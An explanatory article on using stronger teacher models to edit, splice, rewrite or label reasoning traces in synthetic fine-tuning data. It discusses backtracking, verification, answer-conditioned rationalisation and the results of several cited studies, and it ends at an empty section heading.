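# Using stronger models to annotate or edit reasoning traces in synthetic training data

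## What does it mean to edit a reasoning trace, and why is it done?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train models on these traces, many of which other models wrote. Editing a trace means changing it before training starts. A second model, usually a more capable one, may add a check, mark a step as wrong, insert a change of approach or repair a calculation. The model that writes or edits the traces is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. The original trace may come from the teacher, a person or, as in the example below, the student.

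In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to predict example texts token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own attempts, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often combine the two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes four successive stages: SFT on a few thousand conversational traces, RL that mainly rewards correct final answers, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of RL.

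Before that large round of SFT, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. In mathematics, "correct" usually means that the final answer matches the dataset's reference answer, which may itself be wrong. A final-answer filter like this checks nothing else, so it keeps a trace that reaches the right answer despite a false step and discards one that goes wrong only at the last step.

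### What the student learns from an edited trace

SFT adjusts the student to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $y$ is the trace together with its answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The student, with parameters $\theta$, gives $y_t$ the probability $p_\theta$. The switch $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the training loss and 0 for the rest. Developers commonly set it to 0 over the question and 1 over the whole response, as in *Aegis* (2025), so that the student learns to write responses rather than questions.

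A token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training pushes all these probabilities towards 1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the gradient on the target token's score, which is the token's current probability minus one. The tokens least likely to the student therefore get the strongest push, whether or not they are important or true. One example is the word "Wait" when an editor inserts it into a passage that the student would have continued very differently.

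The formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether its step is right, so the student learns the editor's additions along with the text around them. It also learns the errors that the editor corrects, because the trace has to include an error for its correction to make sense. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model with a child who learns to correct mistakes in maths. The child understands that the goal is the right answer, whereas the model imitates the whole trace, "including making the mistake before fixing it".

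Developers can avoid training the student to write errors by masking them, which excludes those tokens from the training loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the loss mask to 0 over a wrong first answer and to 1 over the critique and revision that follow. The student still sees the wrong answer as context but isn't trained to produce it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes one design that trains on the wrong step and another that masks it. Masking requires knowing where the error begins and ends.

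### One wrong answer, six treatments

Suppose three pens cost £4 and a student is asked the price of 18. The student writes "18 × 4 = 72. The answer is £72", mistaking £4 for the price of one pen. The reference answer is £24, because 18 pens make six groups of three. A developer can do at least six things with this sample.

| | Treatment | What the sample becomes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The developer discards it. | Nothing |
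| (b) | The developer puts in the right answer and leaves the reasoning alone. | 18 × 4 = 72. The answer is £24. |
| (c) | A teacher sees the answer 24 and writes a new explanation. | Three pens cost £4. 18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. The answer is £24. |
| (d) | A teacher continues the trace with an inserted correction. | 18 × 4 = 72. Wait, £4 buys three pens, not one. 18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. The answer is £24. |
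| (e) | A teacher changes the wrong step and whatever depends on it. | 18 ÷ 3 × 4 = 24. The answer is £24. |
| (f) | A teacher labels each step. | 18 × 4 = 72 [wrong: £4 is the price of three]. The answer is £72 [follows from the wrong step]. |

Discarding failed traces is the standard choice. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) calls SFT on the remaining traces by its usual name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and points out that the method loses whatever the failed attempts could have shown. Swapping in the right answer produces the worst text in the table, though it seems like the easiest repair. The student practises writing 72 and then 24 with no step between them, and a final-answer filter would accept the sample.

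The new explanation in (c) is an answer-conditioned trace, meaning that its writer saw the reference answer and had to reach it. An answer-blind trace comes from a model that saw only the question. The self-taught reasoner method in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the model the answer as a hint, then deletes the hint from the training sample. The result is called rationalisation, reasoning that justifies an answer the writer already knows. *Why2Speak* (2026) keeps such explanations out of its training data because they are "post hoc by construction". The explanation in the table is sound, but a teacher that had seen the answer, 24, could also have written "4 × 3 = 12, and 12 × 2 = 24", and the filter would have accepted that too. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) uses the term "capture context" for the material a model can see while it writes a training target.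 In (c) the capture context includes the answer, which the student won't have later.

The correction inserted in (d) contains two behaviours that recur in this subject. Verification means explicitly checking a step or result against the problem, as in the remark that £4 buys three pens. Backtracking means explicitly abandoning an earlier step or approach for another. *LogicTrack* (2026) builds similar samples in a fixed order: verified steps, one rejected step, a special backtracking token, then verified steps to the end. It uses a rejected step only if everything before it matches the verified path, which confines the error to that step.

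The edit in (e) leaves no sign that anything went wrong. In a trace this short, the result is hard to distinguish from a new explanation, but in a forty-line trace with a mistake on line thirty, the same kind of edit would keep twenty-nine lines in the student's own words. The main attraction of a small edit is that it keeps more on-policy data, which is text that the student wrote or could easily have written.

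Labelling a trace doesn't change its reasoning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt for a model to tag each step with one of four behaviours. A developer can use the labels to study the data, filter it or decide which tokens to mask. If the labels stay in the text during SFT, the student learns to write them too.

The explanation in (c) illustrates why a trace's correctness, how it was produced, and what the student does with it should be considered separately. Suppose another student wrote exactly the same words without being given the answer. Both traces would be correct, but only one would be a rationalisation. The loss for that one sample would be identical, so a trace's history can affect the student only through its effect on the wording, most likely over many thousands of samples. Neither correctness nor history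 is enough to establish whether the trained student will reach its answers through the steps it writes. A trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer. For example, a student could learn to write the line about three pens in perfect style and still arrive at 24 in some other way.

### Why developers edit

Most written solutions leave out the false starts. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, observe that training data mostly shows the outcome of a decision process and seldom the process, so that models rarely see a mistake that led somewhere useful. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which concerns a line that pivots from point to point. The solution takes a few sentences and no special knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants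 found it. Most would have tried convex hulls or graph theory, which lead nowhere. The internet has plenty of copies of the solution and next to nothing on why those approaches fail. Xiang and colleagues write the real history of such a text as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

where $q$ is the question, the $s$ are the steps on the page, $a$ is the answer and the $z$ are the thoughts that never reached the page. Order suffers as well. People usually write a solution up after they have solved the problem, and Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, note that the conclusions then tend to come before the steps that support them.

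An editor can try to restore the missing thoughts. Du and colleagues, for example, prompted a model to merge a wrong attempt and a correct solution into one text. But nobody recorded the thoughts that led to a textbook proof, so the editor has to make up plausible ones. The pens sample requires a little less invention, because the student did write 72.

A second reason to edit traces is that filtering out incorrect ones removes the problems the student most needs and leaves mostly problems it can already solve. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail, and the problem drops out, with probability $(1-p)^k$. With 16 attempts, a problem that the student solves half the time drops out about once in 65,000 cases, while one that it solves 1% of the time drops out 85% of the time.

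One remedy is to sample more. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) resamples the problems that have no correct response, raising the number of attempts in stages, for example from 2 to 10 to 100. This takes a lot of compute, and if a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, 100 attempts will still produce no correct response 37% of the time. More sampling helps even less when the failure is systematic. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* describes problems on which a model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. A student model that always treats £4 as the price of one pen will answer 72 however many times it is sampled. An editor can turn one of those failures into a usable sample.

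The third motive is a similar difficulty in RL. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of attempts at each question and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Say the student makes 16 attempts at the pens question. Fifteen produce 72 and get a reward of 0, while one includes a check of the price, reaches 24 and gets a reward of 1. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely, including the check. If all 16 attempts produce 72, their rewards are equal, so the gradient is exactly zero and the student learns nothing from the question, as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) explains. *POPE* (2026) describes the same failure on hard problems and calls expert traces a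 natural way to overcome it.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that RL can amplify only the behaviours that appear in successful attempts. They tested the idea on the number game Countdown. If a student never checks its work, RL has no checking to reward, but a round of SFT on edited traces can introduce some before RL begins.

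The scope of this third motive is less certain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's experimental precursor to R1, went into RL without any SFT and still came to write verification and reflection, so not every model needs edited data. Its base model presumably already produced such passages occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already reach, though long training can add some reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes that true gains in capability depend on problems at the edge of what the model can do. Saying that RL can "only amplify" existing behaviours may therefore be slightly too strong. Planting a behaviour by editing seems most justified for students that hardly ever show it.

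### How editing differs from distillation

Editing a reasoning trace means changing its words before a student model trains on it. In plain distillation, the teacher model solves the problem and the student trains on the teacher's trace unchanged, which is how DeepSeek trained its smaller models on data from R1. The teacher normally doesn't see the reference answer, which is used only afterwards to filter the traces. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or rambled, but this is still selection, not editing. It did edit traces at an earlier stage, when annotators and a language model rewrote those for the first small round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the company's general model, DeepSeek-V3, then refined them.

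These methods differ in whose text the student learns to imitate. The teacher writes all of a distilled trace, and a small student may assign low probability to much of it. A trace with an inserted correction or a minimal edit combines text from two writers, with long stretches that are probable under the student and short ones that are not. A new explanation written from the answer is closer to distillation because the teacher writes all of it, though the teacher did not have to find the answer.

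## How does a stronger model put backtracking and verification into a trace?

The correction in the pens example is only one sentence long, but a training set needs hundreds or thousands of corrections, so developers automate the work. They insert wrong steps into finished solutions, turn the record of a search into prose, expand short solutions into long ones, or restyle reasoning that already contains checks and backtracking. The stronger model's role differs from method to method, and the simplest method doesn't use one.

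### Splicing in a wrong step

Splicing starts from a correct solution with steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The developer picks a position $k$, inserts a wrong step $s_k^-$ there, adds a marker that means "go back", and carries on with the correct steps:

$$s_1,\;\dots,\;s_{k-1},\;s_k^{-},\;[\text{backtrack}],\;s_k,\;\dots,\;s_n$$

Retry data, which comes up later in connection with self-correction, likewise puts a correction straight after a wrong step.

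Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, used a program to insert the errors. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 5, 6 and 10 can make 50 through 10 × 6 = 60, 5 × 2 = 10 and 60 − 10 = 50. The program inserted exploration errors, computational errors and rule violations in the ratio 1:2:2. An exploration error is a legal move that departs from the stored solution, such as 10 + 6 = 16. A computational error is false arithmetic, such as 10 × 6 = 62. A rule violation uses a number the player doesn't have, as in 10 × 7 = 70.

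Half of the 500,000 training samples are complete correct solutions. The other half contain a correct beginning and one wrong step, and end with the marker instead of a corrected continuation. Yang and colleagues also masked the wrong step, so the student learns to flag it without being trained to produce it. The backtracking happens outside the model, in a search procedure used at test time. The procedure samples many continuations, deletes the last step of some that end in the marker, samples again from there, and picks the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability.

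With this procedure, a Llama model with one billion parameters solved 73.5% of problems whose targets it had seen in training. The same model trained only on correct solutions, writing one answer in the ordinary way, solved 28.6%. The model trained on the spliced data solved 28.9% when it also wrote one answer, so the gain depended on the search. Backtracking contributed little to that gain, because the procedure reached 70.7% when it only discarded candidates that ended in the marker. The student had learned a useful signal for rejecting steps but had not learned to recover from bad ones.

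*LogicTrack* does include the continuation, and it takes its wrong steps from a model's real failures. A model works through a logic problem one step at a time, listing the premises, any background assumption and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates each step into formal logic. A solver then checks whether the premises contradict the negation of the conclusion, which would prove that the conclusion follows. If the step scores too low, the first model gets notes on the failure and tries again. After two failed retries, it continues from the best-scoring candidate, but the problem is left out of the training set, which contains only traces that reach the correct answer and in which every step eventually passed.

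A rejected step must follow all the same earlier steps as the verified path, which helps keep the spliced trace coherent. If the verified path is A, B, C, D, a failed third step attempted after A and B qualifies. A failed fourth step that followed a different third step doesn't, because splicing would place it after C, and it might depend on something the trace never established. The resulting set has about 6,000 samples with zero, one or several corrections each. The student trains on every token, including the rejected steps that Yang and colleagues would have masked.

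After this training, a Llama model with eight billion parameters got 68% of final answers right, up from 55%, but its steps became no easier to verify. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the solver failed to verify 43% of them, compared with 42% before. *LogicTrack* also includes a control, a Qwen model trained on similar data without backtracking. On every benchmark, its steps were harder to verify than those of the model trained with backtracking. So training on spliced samples appears to produce steps that are easier to verify than training on clean ones does, although the Llama model improved only in its final answers.

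### Turning a search into a monologue

Spliced text has an obvious seam. A developer can get a smoother trace by letting a strong model search for the answer and then rewriting the record as one person's train of thought. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, built about 20,000 training traces this way. They converted multiple-choice medical exam questions into open questions with a single reference answer. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model, acted as teacher, verifier and rewriter:

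```
for each question x with reference answer a:
    repeat up to 3 times:
        record = teacher's first attempt at x
        for round = 1 to 3, while the latest answer fails the verifier:
            strategy = random choice of explore, backtrack, verify, correct
            tell the teacher that its conclusion is false
            add the teacher's next attempt, using strategy, to record
        if the latest answer passes the verifier:
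            monologue = rewrite record as natural first-person thinking
            response  = write a formal answer from monologue
            save (x, monologue, response) and go to the next question
    discard x
```

The verifier compares the teacher's answer with the reference answer and returns only "True" or "False". After a "False", the program chooses whether the teacher should try a new approach (explore), return to an earlier attempt and continue from there (backtrack), examine the current reasoning (verify), or criticise and repair it (correct). The paper limits backtracking to rounds $i \le 2$, which is probably a misprint for $i \ge 2$, because backtracking requires at least two recorded attempts.

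The four prompts differ by only a few words. In each one, Chen and colleagues tell the teacher that they have manually reviewed its conclusion and found it false, although the verdict came from GPT-4o. They add, "Your 'Verification' results must align with mine". The passage in the finished trace that reads like the discovery of a mistake is therefore the teacher's rationalisation of a verdict it had already been given.

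The next attempt falls between answer-conditioned and answer-blind, because the teacher is never shown the reference answer but is told when an attempt is wrong. Each search allows a first answer and three revisions, so if a diagnosis has four plausible candidates, a teacher that is told "false" three times can find the right one by elimination.

The verifier's mistakes also get into the data. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of verdicts by hand and found that the verifier was correct 96.5% of the time at this stage. Plain text matching was correct 70.5% of the time, because medical terms have many synonyms. When the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, the teacher must explain what is wrong with it, and the student may learn that explanation as an example of good checking.

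Chen and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite the text without headings, with casual transitions such as "hmm" and "wait", and with richer, more detailed content. They describe this stage as a way to save tokens, which is odd given the instruction to add detail. Their algorithm verifies the answer before the rewrite but doesn't check the monologue afterwards, so any reasoning the rewriter adds goes unchecked.

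An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these monologues averaged about two points higher across five benchmarks than the same model trained on simple traces, though it scored 1.3 points lower on one. This is weak evidence that backtracking itself helped, because the first model also wrote longer outputs, averaging 712 tokens compared with 281. The simple traces also seem to be the teacher's first attempts, so some of them were presumably wrong.

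Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, assembled the search from smaller pieces. They wanted to reproduce the long reasoning of o1, the model that OpenAI had released that September. Their method has four stages:

1. A maths model with seven billion parameters proposes several possible next steps at each point, which produces a tree of partial solutions.
2. o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, labels each step right or wrong and gives a reason. Only a few of the right steps grow further. Without this pruning, a tree with three options at each of ten steps would need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, generations at the last level alone.
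3. A program walks from the question to a correct answer. At each step on the correct path it may take one detour into a wrong branch, follow that branch to its end and return. It writes down every step it visits, with o1-mini's reason beside each wrong one.
4. GPT-4o smooths the draft into continuous prose, keeping all the wrong steps, reflections and corrections.

The last stage was necessary because models trained on the raw drafts performed poorly. The follow-up report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), explains that a language model is needed because a search tree contains wrong steps but no reflection on them. By then, a month after the first report, the project considered plain distillation the more cost-effective source of long traces.

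Qin and colleagues made only 327 traces with detours, but they had a good control, 327 direct paths from the same trees. They trained the same starting model on each set and tested both resulting models on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model trained on detours scored 47.0%, and the one trained on direct paths scored 38.6%. With a second starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. Both sets used the same questions and trees, so those don't explain the difference. Length might explain it, since traces with detours also give the student more text to learn from.

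### Expanding a short solution

A third approach starts with an existing solution and fills in the thinking around it. For *REL* (Reasoning Enhancement Loop; Simonds, Lau and Bandi, 2024), a person talked aloud while solving problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Speech-to-text software captured false starts that a written solution would have left out. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini then expanded the transcript, following the person's general route and adding brainstorming and checks. If the person had made a mistake, the model kept the faulty reasoning, added a line such as "Ah, I see I've made a mistake here", and continued with correct reasoning from a verified solution.

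A human editor still had to finish each sample. Simonds and colleagues found the models' reflections superficial. The text resembled self-analysis, but the models didn't check the work or find real errors in it. The same thing happened when the team prompted models to reflect and backtrack without a human solution to start from. These models were from 2024, so the finding may not apply to current ones. A final-answer filter can't catch this failure, because a superficial check leaves the answer unchanged.

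After about 100 of these samples, Simonds and colleagues automated the process. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the samples and had it attempt new problems. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the correct solution, located the first model's error and wrote a hint. The first model kept its original working, acknowledged the mistake and continued. If it still failed after two hints, it was given the whole solution and told to work it into its reasoning as if it were its own discovery. The dataset therefore mixes unaided reasoning, reasoning that followed a hint and rationalisation of a supplied solution, and by design readers can't tell from the text which is which.

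GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over three runs, rose from 12.0% to 22.2% after training on the 100 samples in which a person had done the original thinking, and to 27.8% after three rounds of the loop. Most of the gain therefore came from the human-made samples. The loop added fewer than two correct answers on the 30-question exam.

Qin and colleagues also expanded human solutions, from a few lines to thousands of tokens. They asked annotators to record every trial and change of direction, with the reason for it, which gave the model a real history to work from. They then told a language model to split the solution into smaller steps, pause often to assess its progress, and write in "a tone of discovery", as though meeting the problem for the first time.

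### Rewriting for style

Sometimes a trace already contains backtracking and verification, and only the prose needs editing. The best-known example is DeepSeek's "cold-start" data, the small set of rewritten traces on which it first trained R1. The raw traces came from R1-Zero, which already verified and reflected on its reasoning, so the editors had little need to add backtracking.

Style editing can still remove information. Chen and colleagues start from a search record that labels the teacher's attempts and verification passages as separate entries. In the monologue, a "wait" may be the only sign of where one entry ended and the next began. Readers of the finished trace can't tell that an outside verifier prompted the doubt. A developer who wants to study the effect of the verifier's help later has to store the original record alongside the rewritten text.

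### Labelling steps

In annotation in the strict sense, as in the last row of the pens table, a model labels each step of a trace without changing the text. The label gives the step's type, such as planning, checking or backtracking, or marks the step as right or wrong. Qin and colleagues used o1-mini's right-or-wrong labels to choose which branches to extend.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) used labels mainly for measurement. The researchers trained models by RL to infer the best explanation for a set of observations, then had a judge model score the reasoning on seven features. To count as backtracking, a trace had to explicitly identify a flaw and change direction. When RL rewarded only correct answers, one student's average backtracking score rose from 0.69 to 0.93, while its score for considering several explanations fell from 1.22 to 1.16. A model can apparently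 revise more while exploring less, which a single label for "reflection" would have hidden.

Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would strengthen these results, since a model did all the scoring. They chose only two labels as rewards, one for how much of the evidence a trace covers and one for whether it reasons from the evidence to the explanation. They judged that a model could more easily exploit the other labels by writing at length or hedging.

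The crudest way to label a trace is to count words. Qin and colleagues analysed eight published examples of o1's reasoning, found "Wait" 14 times in one mathematical trace of nearly 19,000 tokens, and took the word as a crucial sign of reflection and self-correction. Counting "wait" may be reasonable for o1, but it is a poor test for a student model trained on text whose editor was told to use the word as a transition.

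Two outputs from the model that Qin and colleagues trained illustrate the problem. In the first, the model looks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. It writes "Wait, maybe I'm missing something again" but carries on adding up the digits of small numbers. A keyword counter would record this as a revision, even though the method hasn't changed.

In the second output, the model is solving for the coefficients of a polynomial and makes an arithmetic slip that gives $a = -3.5$ instead of $-3$. It tests this value in another equation and writes that $-16 = -10 - 7$ "checks", although the right-hand side is $-17$. After the next test fails, it writes "Wait a second" and arrives at $-3$, but it attributes the error to the failed test and never finds the slip. A labeller would correctly record one successful revision, but it would have to do the arithmetic to detect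 the false verification and the wrong diagnosis.

Some labels are wrong because of how the developer defines an error. The program of Yang and colleagues, as they describe it, treats a legal Countdown move as an error if it departs from the stored solution. Many Countdown problems have several solutions, so some of those moves may have been good. In an example from *LogicTrack*, the trained student abandons the step "Sally is not opaque", which follows from the premises but is irrelevant to the question. The student emits the marker without giving a reason, so this might not count as backtracking under the definition of Salimi and colleagues. Because definitions differ, comparing rates of backtracking between studies is risky.

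### Where the wrong steps come from

The methods differ most in the origin of the mistakes that they teach students to correct.

| Method | Source of the wrong step | How the error comes to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A program | The program put it there | The marker, then nothing |
| *LogicTrack* | A model's failed attempt | A logic solver rejects it | The marker, then verified steps |
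| Chen and colleagues | The teacher's failed attempt | A verifier compares answers | Another attempt by the teacher |
| Qin and colleagues | A small model similar to the student | o1-mini labels the step | A return to the correct path |
| Simonds and colleagues | A person, later a fine-tuned model | A person or model consults the solution | An admission and a repair |

A developer could also ask the teacher to invent a plausible mistake. This takes little work, but invented errors, like random ones, may be too easy to spot. A student's own mistakes are mostly steps it gave a high probability, which is why it wrote them. A random error usually has a low probability under the student, so the student could do well in training by learning to write "wait" after any step it gives a low probability. That rule would catch 18 ÷ 3 = 7 but miss 18 × 4 = 72, the mistake the student makes in the pens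 example. The teacher's invented errors are probably somewhere between random errors and the student's own. They may be more natural than random errors, but they depend on the teacher's prediction of what a weaker model gets wrong.

The Countdown results fit this account but don't prove it. Four-fifths of the planted errors were false sums or forbidden numbers, which a student can detect by reading one line and the list of allowed numbers. The rest were poor moves, which it can detect only by looking ahead. After training, Yang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter student calculated more accurately than their smaller one but kept failing to reach the target. Its best score was 64.1%, compared with 73.5% for the smaller model. The researchers suspect that the larger model's existing skills favour precise calculation, and suggest more training data. Alternatively, the training may have concentrated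 on mistakes the larger model seldom made.

Real mistakes can make poor training data. Simonds and colleagues removed people's algebra slips from their data after finding that models trained on them began to make errors in calculations they had previously got right. When the mistakes come from a model, that model may not be the student. *LogicTrack* appears to have used one dataset for three students from different families, which would mean that at least two of them learned to correct another model's errors. Even errors collected from the student itself become less representative of the ones it makes as it improves.

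Real errors are also harder to locate. A program that inserts errors can record which tokens it corrupted and mask them without extra work. A person or model has to find the line that contains a real error, and the resulting labels are imperfect. On two sets of labelled steps, o1-mini had F1 scores of 0.855 and 0.880, where F1 combines missed errors and false alarms and a perfect labeller scores 1. Every false alarm that gets through produces a trace that trains the student to abandon a correct step.

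## What can be done with a sample whose final answer is wrong?

When developers sample traces from a model, many end in the wrong answer. Discarding these traces is easy, but it leaves fewer examples of the hardest questions. The alternatives differ mainly in who writes the replacement text and whether that writer sees the reference answer.

### Trying again with the answer as a hint

Many of the later methods build on STaR, the self-taught reasoner method of Zelikman and colleagues. It has no separate teacher. One model attempts every question, then gets a second try at its failures with the reference answer in the prompt:

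```
M(0) = the pretrained model
for round n = 1, 2, ... until accuracy stops rising:
    for each question x with reference answer a:
        (trace, answer) = attempt by M(n-1), given x
        if answer is not a:
            (trace, answer) = attempt by M(n-1), given x and the hint a
        if answer is a:
            save (x, trace, a), with no hint in x
    M(n) = M(0) fine-tuned on the samples saved this round
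```

The filter applies to both attempts. Each round also starts again from the original pretrained model, which reduces overfitting.

Without the second try, the model stops improving once it stops solving new training questions. In addition problems, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, whereas without hints the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the run with hints had ten extra rounds. Rationalised traces covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, so that run barely tested rationalisation in multi-step maths.

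A final-answer filter is weak on multiple-choice questions, because a guess among five options passes 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found traces that reached the right option by asserting, without giving a reason, that the answer must have a certain property and that this option has it. They also tried more random sampling in place of hints, which produced more right answers with bad reasoning and led to worse models. But hints can also harm the trained model. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured large losses in maths accuracy after training on answer-conditioned traces.

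### Correcting without seeing the answer

A stronger model can sometimes correct a wrong solution without being given the reference answer. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a question, a wrong solution and four worked examples of corrections. They asked it to identify the first wrong step, explain the mistake and rewrite the solution from there. They withheld the reference answer from GPT-4 and used it only to filter the results.

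Unlike the inserted corrections of the previous section, the resulting samples, which the paper calls correction data, put the wrong solution in the prompt, so the student isn't trained to write it. For the pens question, the prompt would contain "18 × 4 = 72" and a request to correct it, and the student would learn to write the explanation and the right calculation. An and colleagues fine-tuned students on a mixture of these samples and ordinary solutions, a method they call LeMa. At test time the student solved the problem without writing any corrections, so any benefit had to carry over from correcting given solutions to writing its own.

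The benefit was small but consistent, with all five models improving on all five benchmarks by between 0.3 and 4.6 points. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores come from the best of 20 checkpoints in each run, which probably inflates the results both with and without corrections. To check whether the gain came only from extra text, An and colleagues also held the number of training tokens equal. The 70-billion-parameter model then scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without them.

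A teacher that isn't shown the correct answer can fix only some of the wrong solutions. On MATH, GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of the Llama model's wrong solutions but only 8.0% (217 of 2,696) of GPT-4's own, and its success rate fell sharply on the hardest problems. A current model would correct far more of them, but its success rate should still be low on problems at the limit of its ability, where developers most want new samples.

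The filter also lets through bad diagnoses. An and colleagues graded 50 corrections by hand and found 35 excellent, 11 good except for a poor fit with the earlier steps, and 4 poor. One of the poor ones was for a problem in which Tim, Paul and Tom have 152 photos in total. Tim has 100 fewer than the total, Paul has ten more than Tim, and the task is to find how many Tom has. The wrong solution correctly computed 152 − 100 = 52 but gave this as Tom's number instead of Tim's. GPT-4's correction wrongly identified the subtraction as the error, then reached the right answer, 38. Training on this sample would teach a student model to mark a correct step as wrong.

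### Continuing the wrong trace to the right answer

If the teacher does see the answer, it can explain the answer afresh, as in STaR, or pick up the failed trace and steer it to the right conclusion. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared these options on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Two DeepSeek V4 models supplied the traces for three students of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers prepared the data in five ways:

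1. They kept every trace the teacher wrote, whether its answer was right or wrong.
2. They kept only the traces with right answers.
3. They showed the teacher the reference answer to every question and asked for an explanation.
4. They kept the right traces and replaced each wrong one with an explanation of the reference answer.
5. They kept the right traces and had the teacher continue each wrong one until it arrived at the reference answer.

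The prompt for the fifth method instructs the teacher to write "as if you were the same reasoner noticing a mistake", but not to acknowledge that the earlier attempt was wrong. These instructions are hard to follow together. In a toy example, the first attempt multiplies the sides of a 3 by 2 rectangle to get its perimeter. In the continuation, the teacher points out that this gives the area and adds the four sides instead.

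Goncharov and colleagues found that explaining every answer made the student models worse. They judged corrected traces the most promising, but the final scores don't establish that correction helped. The table shows the percentage accuracy of student models trained on uncorrected traces (the first method) and corrected traces (the fifth), at two limits on reasoning tokens.

| Student | Uncorrected, 4,096 tokens | Corrected, 4,096 tokens | Uncorrected, 2,048 tokens | Corrected, 2,048 tokens |
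|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.09 | 47.80 | 45.55 | 47.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 51.45 | 50.87 | 50.37 | 49.42 |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.27 | 58.81 | 62.43 | 61.26 |
| Mean | 51.61 | 52.49 | 52.78 | 52.65 |

Correction helped one student at both limits, hurt another at both, and had mixed effects on the third. Each score comes from a single training run. When Goncharov and colleagues ran a different method three times, the 95% confidence intervals for individual students at the larger limit were between ±1.9 and ±3.8 points, wider than most of the differences in the table.

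The comparison may understate or miss an effect for two further reasons. The teacher probably answered most questions correctly, in which case most traces in the two datasets are identical. The researchers also cut each training trace to its first 8,192 characters, which shortened about a fifth of them. A correction comes at the end of a trace, so the cut may have removed it from long traces, leaving the student with the wrong reasoning followed directly by the right answer.

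Keeping the teacher's wrong answers in the uncorrected dataset did no detectable harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) provides stronger support for keeping such traces. It reports that training on traces from a stronger model can improve a student model more than training on correct human-written ones, even when the stronger model's final answers are wrong. Many of these traces contain good intermediate steps, and their wording is closer to what the student would write.

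Another change to the training recipe appeared to matter more than correcting traces. In each epoch, Goncharov and colleagues followed 1,024 traces with 256 examples that gave only a question and the letter of its right answer. With randomly chosen questions, this mixture averaged 55.08% (± 0.80), compared with 52.49% for corrected traces alone. Choosing questions on which the student was much less certain than a larger model raised the average to 57.15%. The answer-only examples add just 256 target tokens to about 2.5 million. Better formatting can't explain much of the gain, because the students already gave validly formatted answers almost every time at the smaller limit. But the runs also drew their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the answer-only examples.

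### Repairing the student's own draft

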